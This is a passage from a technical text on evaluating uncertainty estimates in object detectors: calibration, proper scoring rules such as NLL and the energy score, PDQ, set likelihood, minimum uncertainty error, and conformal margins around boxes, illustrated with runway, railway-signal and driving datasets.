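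Fitting a separate function for each class helped much more than the density measure. The score somewhat favours separate functions because it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Once each class has its own function, the density measure lowers the error on corrupted data by only about 0.2 points. Its more accurate version takes about 9 milliseconds, while a simpler one takes 0.6 milliseconds and gives nearly the same result. A runway detector has only one class, so it can't gain anything from class-wise functions and might benefit more from the density measure.

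The training-time methods didn't solve the problem here. On clean data, Cal-DETR worsened D-ECE from 8.6 to 9.3 with cameras and left it at 15.5 with LiDAR. Ensembles and dropout also had slightly higher errors than the unadjusted detectors. Beemelmanns and colleagues suggest that grouping boxes from repeated passes merged neighbouring small objects, such as traffic cones.

They also trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. D-ECE was 10.1 without adjustment, 5.1 with isotonic regression for each class, and 3.6 with the density-aware version. An adjustment can therefore still help in a new city, even if it is no longer exact.

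Adding foggy images to the calibration set only partly solves the problem. Suppose boxes scored 0.9 have a precision of 0.9 in clear air and 0.6 in fog. With equal numbers of clear-air and foggy boxes, the fitted function changes the score to 0.75, which is 0.15 too low in clear air and 0.15 too high in fog, yet a test on the same mixture would give a D-ECE of 0. The developer could fit a separate function for each level of visibility if the aircraft can measure visibility during the approach. Either way, the developer should report the calibration error for each condition separately.

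## Scoring uncertainty about box position and about the whole set of objects

A calibrated confidence score gives the chance that a runway box is correct, but not how far its edges may be from their true positions. Some detectors therefore also output a standard deviation for each edge. An evaluator has to score many boxes and average the results to judge these standard deviations, because a single error may be large or small by chance.

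### Proper scoring rules for a box edge

A scoring rule turns a predicted distribution and the value that actually occurred into one number. For the rules in this section, except PDQ, lower is better. A rule is proper if no prediction scores better, on average, than the true distribution. A detector then gains nothing by exaggerating or hiding its doubt. The Brier score is a proper rule for confidence scores. For box edges, the most common one is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the negative logarithm of the probability density that the prediction gives to the true position. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution,

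NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

where y is the true position of the edge, μ the predicted position and σ the stated spread. Apart from a constant, this is the expression that detectors minimise when they learn to predict variances.

Suppose an edge is 2 pixels from its predicted position. The NLL is 2.92 if the detector stated a spread of 1 pixel, 2.11 for a spread of 2 and 3.03 for a spread of 8. With the spread of 1, most of the NLL comes from the second term, because the error is twice the stated spread. With the spread of 8, the second term is only 0.03, but the first term is large because it grows with the stated spread.

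The same holds on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the average NLL is 2.52 for a stated spread of 3. It rises to 3.32 if the stated spread is halved to 1.5, but only to 2.84 if the spread is doubled to 6.

Because the NLL penalises overconfidence heavily, the average is sensitive to a few bad boxes. An edge that is 20 pixels out with a stated spread of 1 pixel has an NLL of about 201, which adds 0.2 to the average over 1,000 edges. The NLL also depends on image size. Doubling the width and height of an image doubles every error and spread, which adds 0.69 to the NLL of each edge although the predictions are no worse. The evaluator therefore has to convert all boxes to the same pixel scale before comparing detectors.

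### The energy score

Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, recommend a second proper rule, the energy score:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here X and X′ are two independent random draws from the predicted distribution, and E is the average over many draws. The first term is the average distance between the draws and the true position. The second term rewards spread, because without it a detector could improve its score by understating its uncertainty. For a whole box, each draw contains all four edge positions. Harakeh and Waslander use 1,000 draws per box.

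The table shows both scores for the edge that is 2 pixels out.

| Stated spread (pixels) | NLL | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 3.03 | 2.07 |

The energy score is in pixels, and it equals the ordinary error when a detector outputs zero uncertainty. It penalises overstating uncertainty more than understating it. A detector that output zero spread for the edge position would get a slightly better energy score than one that output a spread of 8 pixels, but its NLL would be infinite.

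Harakeh and Waslander trained three types of detector on COCO with each rule. DETR, trained with the NLL, learned to predict wide spreads for accurate and inaccurate boxes alike. Training it with the energy score instead reduced the calibration error of its box distributions from 0.051 to 0.007 and raised its mAP from 37.1 to 40.0. This error compares predicted probabilities with the share of true positions that agree with them. For Faster R-CNN, the choice of rule made almost no difference. Harakeh and Waslander link this difference between the detectors to the boxes used in training, since DETR learns from many boxes that barely overlap an object and Faster R-CNN learns from few.

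They also tried a third training method, which pushes each stated spread towards the error observed on that box. It produced the narrowest spreads. Its energy scores were similar to those of detectors trained with the energy score, but its NLL was much worse. Reporting only the energy score would have hidden this overconfidence, so Harakeh and Waslander advise reporting both scores.

### Comparing stated spreads with observed errors

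Neither score shows directly whether the spreads are too wide or too narrow. A simple check is to average the normalised squared error, (y − μ)² / σ², for each edge. The average should be 1. If it is 4, typical errors are twice the stated spread. The developer can find this factor on the calibration set, double every spread, and confirm the correction on a test set.

An average normalised squared error of 1 doesn't show that the individual spreads are informative. Suppose a detector states a spread of 5 pixels for every edge, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1 pixel on half the runways and 7 on the rest. The normalised squared error averages 0.04 on the first half and 1.96 on the second, so the overall average is 1. The developer should therefore compute this average separately for different distances and different stated spreads.

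A calibration error can also hide large errors, because it counts how many true positions fall in each part of the predicted distribution but doesn't measure how far out the worst ones are. Feng and colleagues tested two methods that derive the spread from the scatter of overlapping boxes. On images like those in training, both had a calibration error of about 0.04, as good as the best method in the study. But their NLLs were 2,422 and 2,807, compared with 13 to 16 for the methods that predict variances.

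An NLL of 2,422 for the four edges of a box implies a normalised squared error of about 1,200 per edge, or errors about 35 times the stated spread. A few boxes probably cause most of the high NLL. If the overlapping boxes are nearly identical, their scatter is close to zero even when all of them are in the wrong place.

### Probability-based Detection Quality

The NLL and energy score of an edge ignore missed objects and wrong classes. Probability-based Detection Quality (PDQ) was designed to combine everything in one figure between 0 and 1, where higher is better. It is the combined score in the earlier comparison of dropout and ensembles, on which Yang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues disagreed. An evaluator computes it as follows:

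1. Discard boxes below a chosen confidence threshold.
2. For each pair of a real object and a remaining box, compute a spatial quality Q_S for the position and its stated spread, and a label quality Q_L for the class probabilities.
3. Combine them as √(Q_S × Q_L), so a pair scores zero if either quality is zero.
4. Match each object to at most one box so that the total quality is as high as possible.
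5. Divide that total by the number of real objects plus the number of false boxes.

In the earlier example, the detector returned four boxes for three runways, and two of the boxes were correct. Suppose the correct boxes have spatial qualities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their label qualities equal their confidences of 0.95 and 0.70. The pairs score 0.75 and 0.53. Dividing their total of 1.28 by 5, the number of runways plus the two false boxes, gives a PDQ of 0.26. The missed runway lowers the PDQ because it is included in the 5 but adds nothing to the total.

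Harakeh and Waslander argue that PDQ is not proper. They took one real box and three predictions with the same stated spread of about 7 pixels.

| Prediction | NLL | Energy score | Spatial quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edge 15 pixels too far in | 20.49 | 23.10 | 51.9% |
| Every edge 15 pixels too far out | 20.49 | 23.10 | 46.0% |
| Every edge 14 pixels too far out | 19.33 | 21.21 | 50.0% |

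Both proper rules rank the third prediction first because its error is smallest. Spatial quality instead favours the box that is too small, because its separate parts for the object's pixels and the surrounding background penalise undersized and oversized boxes unequally.

This example shows a bias but is not a complete proof, because properness concerns the average over many outcomes. On a single outcome, two proper rules can rank predictions differently, as the NLL and the energy score do for spreads of 0 and 8 pixels.

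The label quality shows more directly that the pair score is not a proper scoring rule, because a detector can score better by overstating its confidence. Suppose an object has a true probability of 0.9 of being a car and 0.1 of being a truck, and the spatial quality is 1. If Q_L is the probability given to the correct class, a detector that outputs the true probabilities gets an average pair score of 0.9 × √0.9 + 0.1 × √0.1, or 0.885. A detector that gives "car" a probability of 1 gets an average of 0.9.

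Contestants in a 2019 competition that used PDQ exploited this weakness by replacing their class probabilities with 1 for the most likely class and 0 for the others. Harakeh and Waslander report that this gave a higher PDQ than any attempt to state the probabilities accurately. In the runway example, the same change would raise PDQ from 0.26 to 0.28, because the penalty for a false box does not depend on its confidence.

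For the same reason, PDQ depends heavily on the confidence threshold. In *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction*, Hess, Petersson and Svensson (2022) computed PDQ for a DETR detector with a well-chosen threshold and with none. PDQ dropped from 0.262 to 0.033 without the threshold, although the extra boxes all had low confidence.

### How the matching rule affects the score

The evaluator must match a box to a real object before computing its NLL or energy score. Harakeh and Waslander sort boxes by their best IoU with any real object. They count a box as a localisation error if that IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5, and as a false positive if it is 0.1 or less. A false positive has no true position, so they can report only its predicted spread. They leave out missed objects.

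The cut-off can hide the errors that the spread should warn about. Feng and colleagues scored box position only for boxes with an IoU above 0.7, and found that their measures of box uncertainty barely changed between the dataset used for training and two other driving datasets, although mAP fell sharply on one of them. They suggest that the cut-off may be the reason, since it removes badly placed boxes before scoring. The average NLL can even improve when a detector gets worse, because a box with a large error and a narrow spread drops out of the calculation if its IoU falls from 0.71 to 0.69.

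Matching is also ambiguous when several boxes surround one object. Hess and colleagues show a photograph of a person for whom DETR returned two boxes, a badly placed one with a confidence of 0.96 and a well-placed one with a confidence of 0.4. The image doesn't determine which box the evaluator should match to the person. Matching the first gives a large position error, while matching the second gives a good position but a confidence that is too low.

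### One likelihood for the whole image

Hess and colleagues avoid this choice by treating the objects in an image as a random set, whose size and contents are both uncertain. Each output box stands for one possible object. It exists with probability r, and if it exists, its class and position follow the predicted distributions. The score is the NLL of the complete set of labelled objects, added up over every possible way of pairing objects with boxes. For one real object y and two boxes, the likelihood is

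L = r₁ p₁(y) (1 − r₂) + r₂ p₂(y) (1 − r₁)

where p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the densities that the two boxes give to the object's class and position.

This example uses only one edge of the person's box, with made-up errors and spreads. The box with confidence 0.96 is 30 pixels out with a stated spread of 10, and the box with confidence 0.4 is 2 pixels out with a spread of 4. The pairing with the more confident box contributes 0.00026 to the likelihood, and the pairing with the other contributes 0.00141. The total gives an NLL of 6.40, with about 85 percent of the likelihood coming from the less confident box. A detector that returned only one box, 2 pixels out with a spread of 4 and a confidence of 0.96, would have an NLL of 2.47.

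If an image contains more objects than boxes, no complete pairing exists, so the likelihood is zero and the score infinite. Hess and colleagues therefore add a model of undetected objects, a Poisson process, which allows any number of extra objects. They build it from the boxes with a confidence below 0.1. For the most likely pairing, the score then splits into parts:

NLL ≈ − Σ_matched log(r p_class) − Σ_matched log p_box − Σ_false log(1 − r) + Λ − Σ_missed log λ(y)

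λ(y) is the density of undetected objects that the model expects at y, and Λ is the total number it expects in the image. The formula covers class, position, false boxes and missed objects. Unlike PDQ, it charges for a false box according to its confidence, so a false box costs 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.22 at 0.2.

Harakeh and Waslander had trained detectors with the energy score. Hess and colleagues scored these detectors, and also trained each type further to minimise the set NLL, without the model of undetected objects. The last column of the table is their total penalty for missed objects divided by the penalty for each one.

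| Detector and training | Set NLL | mAP | Cost of false boxes | Missed objects per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, energy score | 120.3 | 0.407 | 17.6 | 0.7 |
| DETR, set likelihood | 124.2 | 0.389 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| RetinaNet, energy score | 127.7 | 0.362 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| RetinaNet, set likelihood | 121.0 | 0.361 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, energy score | 140.5 | 0.373 | 12.9 | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, set likelihood | 117.8 | 0.326 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

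Training on the set likelihood greatly reduced the penalty from false boxes but left more objects without a matching box. The detector with the best set NLL, Faster R-CNN, missed 2.3 of about 7 objects per image. It scored well partly because its low-confidence boxes described the missed objects fairly accurately. A landing system that ignores such boxes would fail to detect the runway. Hess and colleagues suggest that RetinaNet trained with the energy score may be the better choice where recall matters most. A developer should therefore check the parts of the score as well as the total.

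The method also has costs and assumptions:

- The number of possible pairings grows extremely fast with the number of objects and boxes. Hess and colleagues use only the 25 most likely pairings and found that adding more did not change the result. This works best when objects are fairly well separated.
- The formula treats the boxes as independent of each other. Two boxes around the same person are not independent, because at most one of them can be right.
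- The evaluator has to choose the shape of the box distribution. A Laplace distribution, which allows more large errors than a Gaussian, gave considerably better scores for every detector, so part of the score reflects this choice.
- Some scores were infinite for the Faster R-CNN trained with the energy score, and Hess and colleagues excluded the detections responsible. Its 140.5 is therefore too favourable. A false box with a stated confidence of exactly 1 would have this effect.

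The score from Hess and colleagues still depends on a chosen limit of 0.1 for the model of undetected objects, although they describe it as threshold-free. This limit matters less than an IoU cut-off because it doesn't remove any box or object from the calculation.

### Minimum uncertainty error

Some developers only need to know whether uncertainty can separate correct boxes from wrong ones. The minimum uncertainty error (mUE) measures this with a simple rule that accepts every box whose uncertainty is at or below a threshold δ and rejects the rest:

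UE(δ) = ½ × (share of correct boxes rejected) + ½ × (share of wrong boxes accepted)

The mUE is the lowest error over all thresholds. It is 0 if some threshold perfectly separates the correct boxes from the wrong ones, and 0.5 if uncertainty is useless for separating them. In the runway example, the correct boxes have uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.30, and the wrong ones have 0.20 and 0.45. A threshold of 0.1 rejects one of the two correct boxes and accepts no wrong ones, so the error is 0.25. A threshold of 0.4 accepts both correct boxes and one wrong one, which also gives 0.25. No threshold gives a lower error, so the mUE is 0.25.

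Like AUROC, the mUE depends only on the order of the uncertainties. Multiplying them all by ten would leave it unchanged, so it does not measure calibration. It also does not account for missed objects. The mUE is optimistic because the evaluator picks the best threshold after seeing which boxes are wrong. If the evaluator picks separate thresholds for clear and foggy images, the result may not show that a threshold chosen in clear weather fails in fog. A developer should also report the error at a threshold fixed on the calibration set.

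### Comparing the estimation methods

In 2020, Feng and colleagues found no earlier study of probabilistic detectors that used a proper scoring rule. Most earlier studies reported only mAP. Feng and colleagues trained versions of one detector, RetinaNet, on the driving dataset BDD100K. The table shows results on new images from that dataset.

| Method | mAP | PDQ | NLL of box position |
|---|---|---|---|
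| Predicted variances | 28.5 | 33.3 | 15.3 |
| Predicted variances, overlapping boxes merged | 28.7 | 36.6 | 13.1 |
| Predicted variances and dropout | 27.5 | 32.3 | 15.4 |
| Predicted variances and ensemble of five | 29.2 | 33.2 | 15.2 |
| Dropout only | 28.1 | 18.2 | 2,807 |

The methods have nearly equal mAP, but their estimated spreads differ enormously. Adding dropout or an ensemble to predicted variances barely changed the NLL. This result, which does not depend on PDQ, supports the conclusion of Feng and colleagues that the extra passes were not worth the computation.

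The best method merges overlapping boxes according to their stated spreads, whereas the usual clean-up step keeps one box and deletes the others. It processed about 10 images a second, compared with 15 for predicted variances alone. It was the only method whose box spreads had an mUE clearly below 0.48. For the other methods, the stated spread barely helped distinguish correct boxes from incorrect ones.

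Feng and colleagues then tested the detectors on two other driving datasets, KITTI and Lyft. The calibration error of the class probabilities rose to similar levels on both, although mAP fell only slightly on KITTI and by more than 30 points on Lyft. The two methods without predicted variances did well on BDD100K but had the worst-calibrated box positions on Lyft, so a test on familiar images alone would have missed this weakness.

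A more recent comparison comes from a diploma thesis at TU Wien. Hofstätter (2025), in *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection*, compared four ways of estimating class uncertainty in YOLO11n, a small detector for devices with little computing power:

- The baseline uses 1 minus the highest class confidence and needs no changes to the detector.
- The ensemble has three copies of the final classification layers, which share the rest of the network.
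- Dropout runs the final classification layers 15 times.
- The evidential method adds an output that estimates how much support the training data give to a prediction, and needs only one pass.

Hofstätter trained the detectors on Cityscapes or KITTI, which mostly show clear weather, and tested them on Cityscapes with simulated fog, Cityscapes with simulated rain, BDD100K and nuImages. The table shows averages over the four test sets for detectors trained on Cityscapes. The last column gives the speed on a processor without a graphics card, measured only on the rain images.

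| Method | mAP at an IoU of 0.5 | mUE | AUROC | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.278 | 0.178 | 0.901 | 21.0 |
| Ensemble | 0.264 | 0.245 | 0.827 | 16.2 |
| Dropout | 0.273 | 0.244 | 0.824 | 6.8 |
| Evidential | 0.278 | 0.180 | 0.897 | 19.0 |

The baseline had the lowest mUE on every test set, and the evidential method was always close behind. Training on KITTI gave similar results, with an mUE of 0.172 for the baseline and about 0.27 for the ensemble and dropout. In *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), a summary for netidee, the Austrian programme that funded the work, Hofstätter recommends none of the three more complex methods for this kind of use.

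How Hofstätter calculated uncertainty may explain part of the gap. The ensemble and dropout versions use entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. The interim report *Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches* (netidee, 2025) also applied entropy to the baseline detector, where it did significantly worse than 1 minus confidence.

A likely reason is that YOLO11 scores each class separately, so low scores for every class can indicate that a box may contain no object. Hofstätter removes this information by rescaling the scores to add up to 1 before computing entropy for the ensemble and dropout. For example, a box with a "car" score of 0.88 and one with a "car" score of 0.27 can have the same entropy if the other class scores are in the same proportion to the "car" score in both boxes. The comparison would be fairer if all the methods used 1 minus their average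 confidence.

Hofstätter attributes the baseline's success to good calibration, but the study doesn't show this. All four of the study's uncertainty measures depend only on how the boxes rank by confidence, so halving every confidence score would leave them unchanged. The baseline's recall also averaged only 0.26 on the test sets, and none of these measures counts the objects it missed.

The results also do not cover box position or unknown kinds of object. Hofstätter notes that the complex methods might help more with unknown objects, and Franchi and colleagues found dropout best at recognising them in bad weather. For a runway detector, 1 minus confidence is a sensible starting point for flagging wrong boxes, and a slower method should replace it only if it performs better on the developer's own uncertainty set.

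## Testing guaranteed margins around boxes

The spreads that detectors output for their box edges are not guaranteed, and some are far too narrow. Conformal prediction uses the detector's errors on the calibration set to choose a margin, so that the enlarged box contains the true one at a chosen rate on similar images. The method works with any detector and needs no retraining. It suits a landing system, which needs a crop that contains the whole runway.

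### Calculating the margin

The developer runs the finished detector on the calibration set and pairs its boxes with the labelled objects. For each pair, the developer calculates how far the box would have to grow on every side to contain the true one:

m = max( l̂ − l, t̂ − t, r − r̂, b − b̂ )

Here l, t, r and b are the true left, top, right and bottom edges, in pixels from the top left corner of the image. The letters with hats are the predicted edges. If a predicted box is 3 pixels short on the left and 6 pixels short at the top, and reaches past the runway on the other two sides, m is 6.

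With n calibration cases and an allowed failure rate α, the developer sorts the margins from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 999 cases and an allowed failure rate of 10 percent, this is the 900th smallest. If that margin is 7 pixels, the system adds 7 pixels to each side of every new box.

This works because a new case, drawn in the same way as the 999 calibration cases, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the cases are ranked by the margin they need. In 900 of those places, the new case needs a margin no larger than the 900th smallest calibration margin. This holds however the errors are distributed and however good the detector is, although a poor detector gets a larger margin.

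The 90 percent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. A set that happens to contain many easy cases can give a margin that is too small. With 999 cases, coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points across calibration sets, so about one set in twenty gives coverage below 88.4 percent. With 99 cases, the standard deviation is 3 points.

Measuring coverage on a limited test set adds more random variation. With 1,000 independent test cases, the combined standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 88.5 percent does not indicate a mistake. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* gives a much narrower range for measured coverage, from the target to 1/(n + 1) above it, but this range applies only to the average over many calibration sets.

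Many developers calculate a separate margin for each edge. To keep the total failure rate at 10 percent, they allow each edge to fail in 2.5 percent of cases, and so take the 975th smallest of 999 margins. These margins usually cover more boxes than intended, because errors on several edges often occur together. *TriCCOT* (2026) uses such edge-by-edge margins to enlarge boxes around objects in space before a second model classifies the contents, similar to how a landing system crops the runway.

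The margin can be a number of pixels (additive) or a share of the box's width and height (multiplicative). A multiplicative margin adds fewer pixels to small boxes than to large ones.

### What is guaranteed

The formal guarantee is

P(the enlarged box contains the true box) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent random draws from one source satisfy this, but 999 frames from ten filmed approaches do not.

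The guarantee holds on average over all cases, not for any particular image, so coverage can be much lower in some conditions. Suppose three quarters of the runways are distant and the margin covers 99 percent of them. If it covers only 63 percent of the near ones, whose larger boxes have larger errors in pixels, overall coverage is still 90 percent.

Margins calculated from pairs of predicted and true boxes do not protect against missed objects. If the detector finds 80 percent of runways and the margin is wide enough for 90 percent of those, the system encloses only 72 percent of all runways.

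### Railway signals

An early safety application was detecting light signals from a train driver's cab. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) took 1,395 images, at least 3 seconds apart, from videos of 25 French railway lines and labelled 2,382 signals. They used DiffusionDet, a detector trained on COCO that already recognised traffic lights. They calibrated the margins on 700 images and tested them on 395.

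Before the adjustment, only 10.6 percent of the detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes. Additive margins raised this to 92.1 percent and multiplicative margins to 89.4 percent, against a target of 90 percent. The low starting figure is unsurprising, because if each edge is equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the true one, and the four are independent, a box contains the whole object only one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time.

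The multiplicative margins were 22 percent of the box's width on the left and 21 percent on the right, and 37 percent of its height at the top and 21 percent at the bottom. A 20 by 50 pixel box therefore grows to about 29 by 79 pixels, which is 2.26 times its original area. Andéol and colleagues do not report keeping each line's images together when they split the data, so coverage on a new line could be lower.

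*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a larger study from the same year, used 3,414 images from 41 videos. With additive margins on DiffusionDet, a separate margin for each edge covered 96 percent of detected signals and made the sides of the boxes 1.88 times as long on average. A single margin per box, as in the formula for m, covered 92 percent and made the sides 1.53 times as long.

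The study also set margins that count missed signals, using conformal risk control. This method replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a box contains its object with a loss between 0 and 1 that cannot rise as the boxes grow. One such loss is the share of an image's signals that do not lie entirely inside the boxes. The developer takes the smallest margin for which

(sum of the losses on the n calibration images + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

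The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. With 999 images and α = 0.1, the losses may add up to at most 99. If every loss is 0 or 1, at most 99 failures are allowed, so the result is again the 900th smallest margin.

The table compares the additive margins needed for only the detected signals with those needed for all signals. It reports AP at an IoU of 0.3 and gives the margins as the average factor by which the box sides grow.

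| Detector | AP | Detected signals only | All signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, not retrained | 0.23 | 1.35 | unattainable |
| DETR, not retrained | 0.29 | 1.81 | unattainable |
| DiffusionDet, not retrained | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on signals | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, retrained on signals | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 |

The retrained YOLOv5m needs the smallest margin for the signals it detects but by far the largest for all signals, so a developer who reported only the margins for detected signals would rank it first. Its boxes fit well, but it draws so few that the only way to cover a missed signal is to stretch a box from elsewhere in the image. No margin reaches the target for the first two detectors, because they drew no box in too many of the images with signals.

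### Choosing the threshold, margin and classes together

Lowering the confidence threshold is a better remedy for missed objects than stretching boxes across the image. The SeqCRC method, from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025), calibrates the threshold first. It then uses the same images to calibrate a box margin and a rule for listing each object's possible classes.

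Using the same images twice would normally undermine the guarantee, because the margin depends on a threshold fitted to those images. SeqCRC therefore calculates two slightly different thresholds. The system uses the more cautious one in operation, and the developer uses the other to set the margin and class rule. The permitted risks for position and class must each exceed the permitted risk for the threshold by at least 1/(n + 1). Adding the permitted risks for position and class gives a limit for both tasks together.

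Andéol and colleagues calibrated on 2,500 COCO validation images and tested on another 2,500. The table shows results for a DETR detector with a total permitted risk of 0.1. Each row uses whichever other settings gave the smallest output.

| What the loss measures | Permitted risk | Measured risk | Size of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there are fewer boxes than objects | 0.02 | 0.019 | 26.4 boxes per image |
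| Shortfall of boxes, as a share of the objects | 0.02 | 0.018 | 18.9 boxes per image |
| Whether too few objects lie fully inside their boxes | 0.05 | 0.045 | sides 1.63 times as long |
| Share of objects not fully inside their boxes | 0.05 | 0.049 | sides 1.58 times as long |
| Share of object area outside the boxes | 0.05 | 0.051 | sides 1.06 times as long |
| Share of objects whose class is not listed | 0.05 | 0.051 | 1.04 classes per box |

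The measured risks are close to the permitted ones, and the small excesses are within chance variation. Allowing a small part of each object to fall outside the box greatly reduces the margin. However, a landing system could not use that looser loss, because a runway with 95 percent of its area inside the box may still have a corner outside.

The losses used to set the threshold only count boxes, so boxes on empty ground can satisfy them. The position loss checks where the boxes are. Nothing limits false alarms, and COCO images contain only about 7 objects on average, so most of the 19 or 26 boxes per image must be duplicates or mistakes.

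The table also makes the combined result look better than it is, because the small margins and short class lists come from different settings. They depend on how the developer pairs boxes with objects:

| Pairing by | Growth of the sides | Classes listed per box |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Both | 1.40 | 8.7 |

When the pairing uses only position, the nearest box may have the wrong class, and the system has to list more than half of COCO's 80 classes to include the right one. A runway detector doesn't have this problem because it has only one class.

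With a total permitted risk of 0.2, the margins for YOLOv8 were much larger than those for DETR. When the loss was the share of objects not fully inside their boxes, the sides of the boxes grew by a factor of 3.9 for YOLOv8 and 1.3 for DETR. A software error may explain part of this difference. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) reran the published code with YOLOv8 and got smaller boxes than originally reported. They suspect a fault in how the code rescales boxes when it processes several images at once.

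### Runways and conformal mean average precision

Zouzou and colleagues applied edge-by-edge margins to two small YOLO detectors on the first version of the LARD runway dataset. They also defined conformal mean average precision (C-mAP), in which a true positive must contain the entire runway as well as reach the usual IoU threshold, here 0.5. When a predicted box contains the true box, the IoU is the true box's area divided by the predicted box's area, so a true positive can have at most twice the area of the true box.

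The target was a coverage of only 70 percent.

| Detector and margin | Coverage | Average margin (pixels) | mAP | C-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | not reported | 0 | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, additive | 77.1% | 8.8 | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, multiplicative | 75.9% | 12.2 | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, none | not reported | 0 | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, additive | 75.7% | 7.0 | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, multiplicative | 73.9% | 9.9 | 96.7 | 52.7 |

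Without margins, the detectors have an excellent mAP but a C-mAP near zero, because their boxes almost always cut off a little of the runway. A less strict score, averaged over requirements that the box contain 80 to 100 percent of the runway's area, rose from 46.9 for the original YOLOv5 to 80.7 with additive margins.

Additive margins lower mAP more than multiplicative ones because they enlarge small boxes too much. Adding 9 pixels to each side of a perfect 200 × 200 pixel box reduces its IoU to 0.84. The same margin on a 20 × 20 pixel box reduces it to 0.28, so a well-placed box on a distant runway becomes a false positive.

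C-mAP adds little information beyond coverage here. Each image has one labelled runway, and the detectors find nearly all of them. If a box's confidence is unrelated to whether it contains the runway, precision stays near the coverage c as the confidence threshold falls, and recall rises no higher than c. The area under the precision-recall curve is then about c². For the four sets of margins this gives 59, 58, 57 and 55, only slightly above the published scores. Even a coverage of 90 percent would produce a C-mAP of only about 81, so C-mAP can be well below the share of runways that the system encloses.

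At 77 percent coverage, almost one crop in four would cut off part of the runway, which is far too many for landing. A developer also can't infer much from this figure about real cameras, since only about 4 percent of the LARD test images are real.

### Judging coverage and size together

A box as large as the image always contains the runway, so coverage is useful only alongside a measure of size. The interval score, a proper scoring rule, combines the two for each edge:

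interval score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance of the true edge outside it

With α = 0.1, an interval 20 pixels wide scores 20 if it contains the true edge and 60 if the edge lies 2 pixels outside it, and lower scores are better.

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* used this score to compare fixed margins with margins that grow with the detector's own uncertainty. To set the growing margins, the developer divides each calibration error by the spread that the detector predicted for that edge and takes the required quantile of these ratios. The system then multiplies this quantile by the predicted spread of each new edge. Each of a box's four edges was allowed to fail in 10 percent of cases, so the target for the whole box was 60 percent. A detector trained on BDD100K processed images from CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes.

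| Dataset | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | IoU, fixed | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0 | 80.4 |
| BDD100K | 74% | 72% | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8 | 50.6 |

Scaling also lowered the interval score by 18, 8 and 11 percent. Part of the higher IoU comes from covering fewer boxes, which allows smaller margins. A comparison on KITTI, with a stricter target and predicted sets of classes, is fairer because both kinds of margin covered 88 percent of boxes. IoU was 59.0 with fixed margins and 70.2 with scaled ones, so scaling improves IoU even at the same coverage.

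The developer should report both coverage and size for each distance band, airport and visibility level. With 200 independent cases in a band and coverage near 90 percent, the coverage estimate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

If coverage is low in one band, the developer can calculate a separate margin for it. The bands must depend on something available to the system in flight, such as the size of the predicted box. Each band needs its own calibration cases, and the paper cites a recommendation of about 1,000 per class for stable margins. Many developers would have to settle for two or three broad bands.

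### Coverage on shifted images

A margin calibrated in clear air can fail in fog. Suppose a 7-pixel margin covers 90 percent of runways in clear air and a 3.5-pixel margin covers 65 percent. If every box needs twice the margin in fog that it would need in clear air, the 7-pixel margin covers only 65 percent of runways in fog.

A change in the mixture of cases alone can lower coverage. In the example where the margin covers 99 percent of distant runways and 63 percent of near ones, coverage drops from 90 to 72 percent if the share of near runways rises from one quarter to three quarters. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that coverage fell below the target when the proportions of the classes changed, and also on images from a different source. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new source restored coverage.

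Taylor and colleagues measured how far detectors lose a related guarantee, which limits missed objects instead of box errors. They calibrated the confidence threshold of a YOLOv8 detector on BDD100K images from clear days, so that the detector would miss at most 20 percent of objects on average. At night it missed 28 to 36 percent. Calibrating a separate threshold for each night-time condition brought misses back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

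On real bad-weather photographs from the DAWN dataset, a detector with one threshold for all conditions missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses between 18.8 and 19.4 percent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. Recalibration can therefore restore a guarantee without making the detector usable, so the developer also has to report false alarms.

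The CODA results do not contradict this, even though coverage stayed above its target. The paper calibrated the margins on some CODA images and tested them on others. CODA differs from the detector's training data, but the guarantee depends only on the calibration and test cases being alike.

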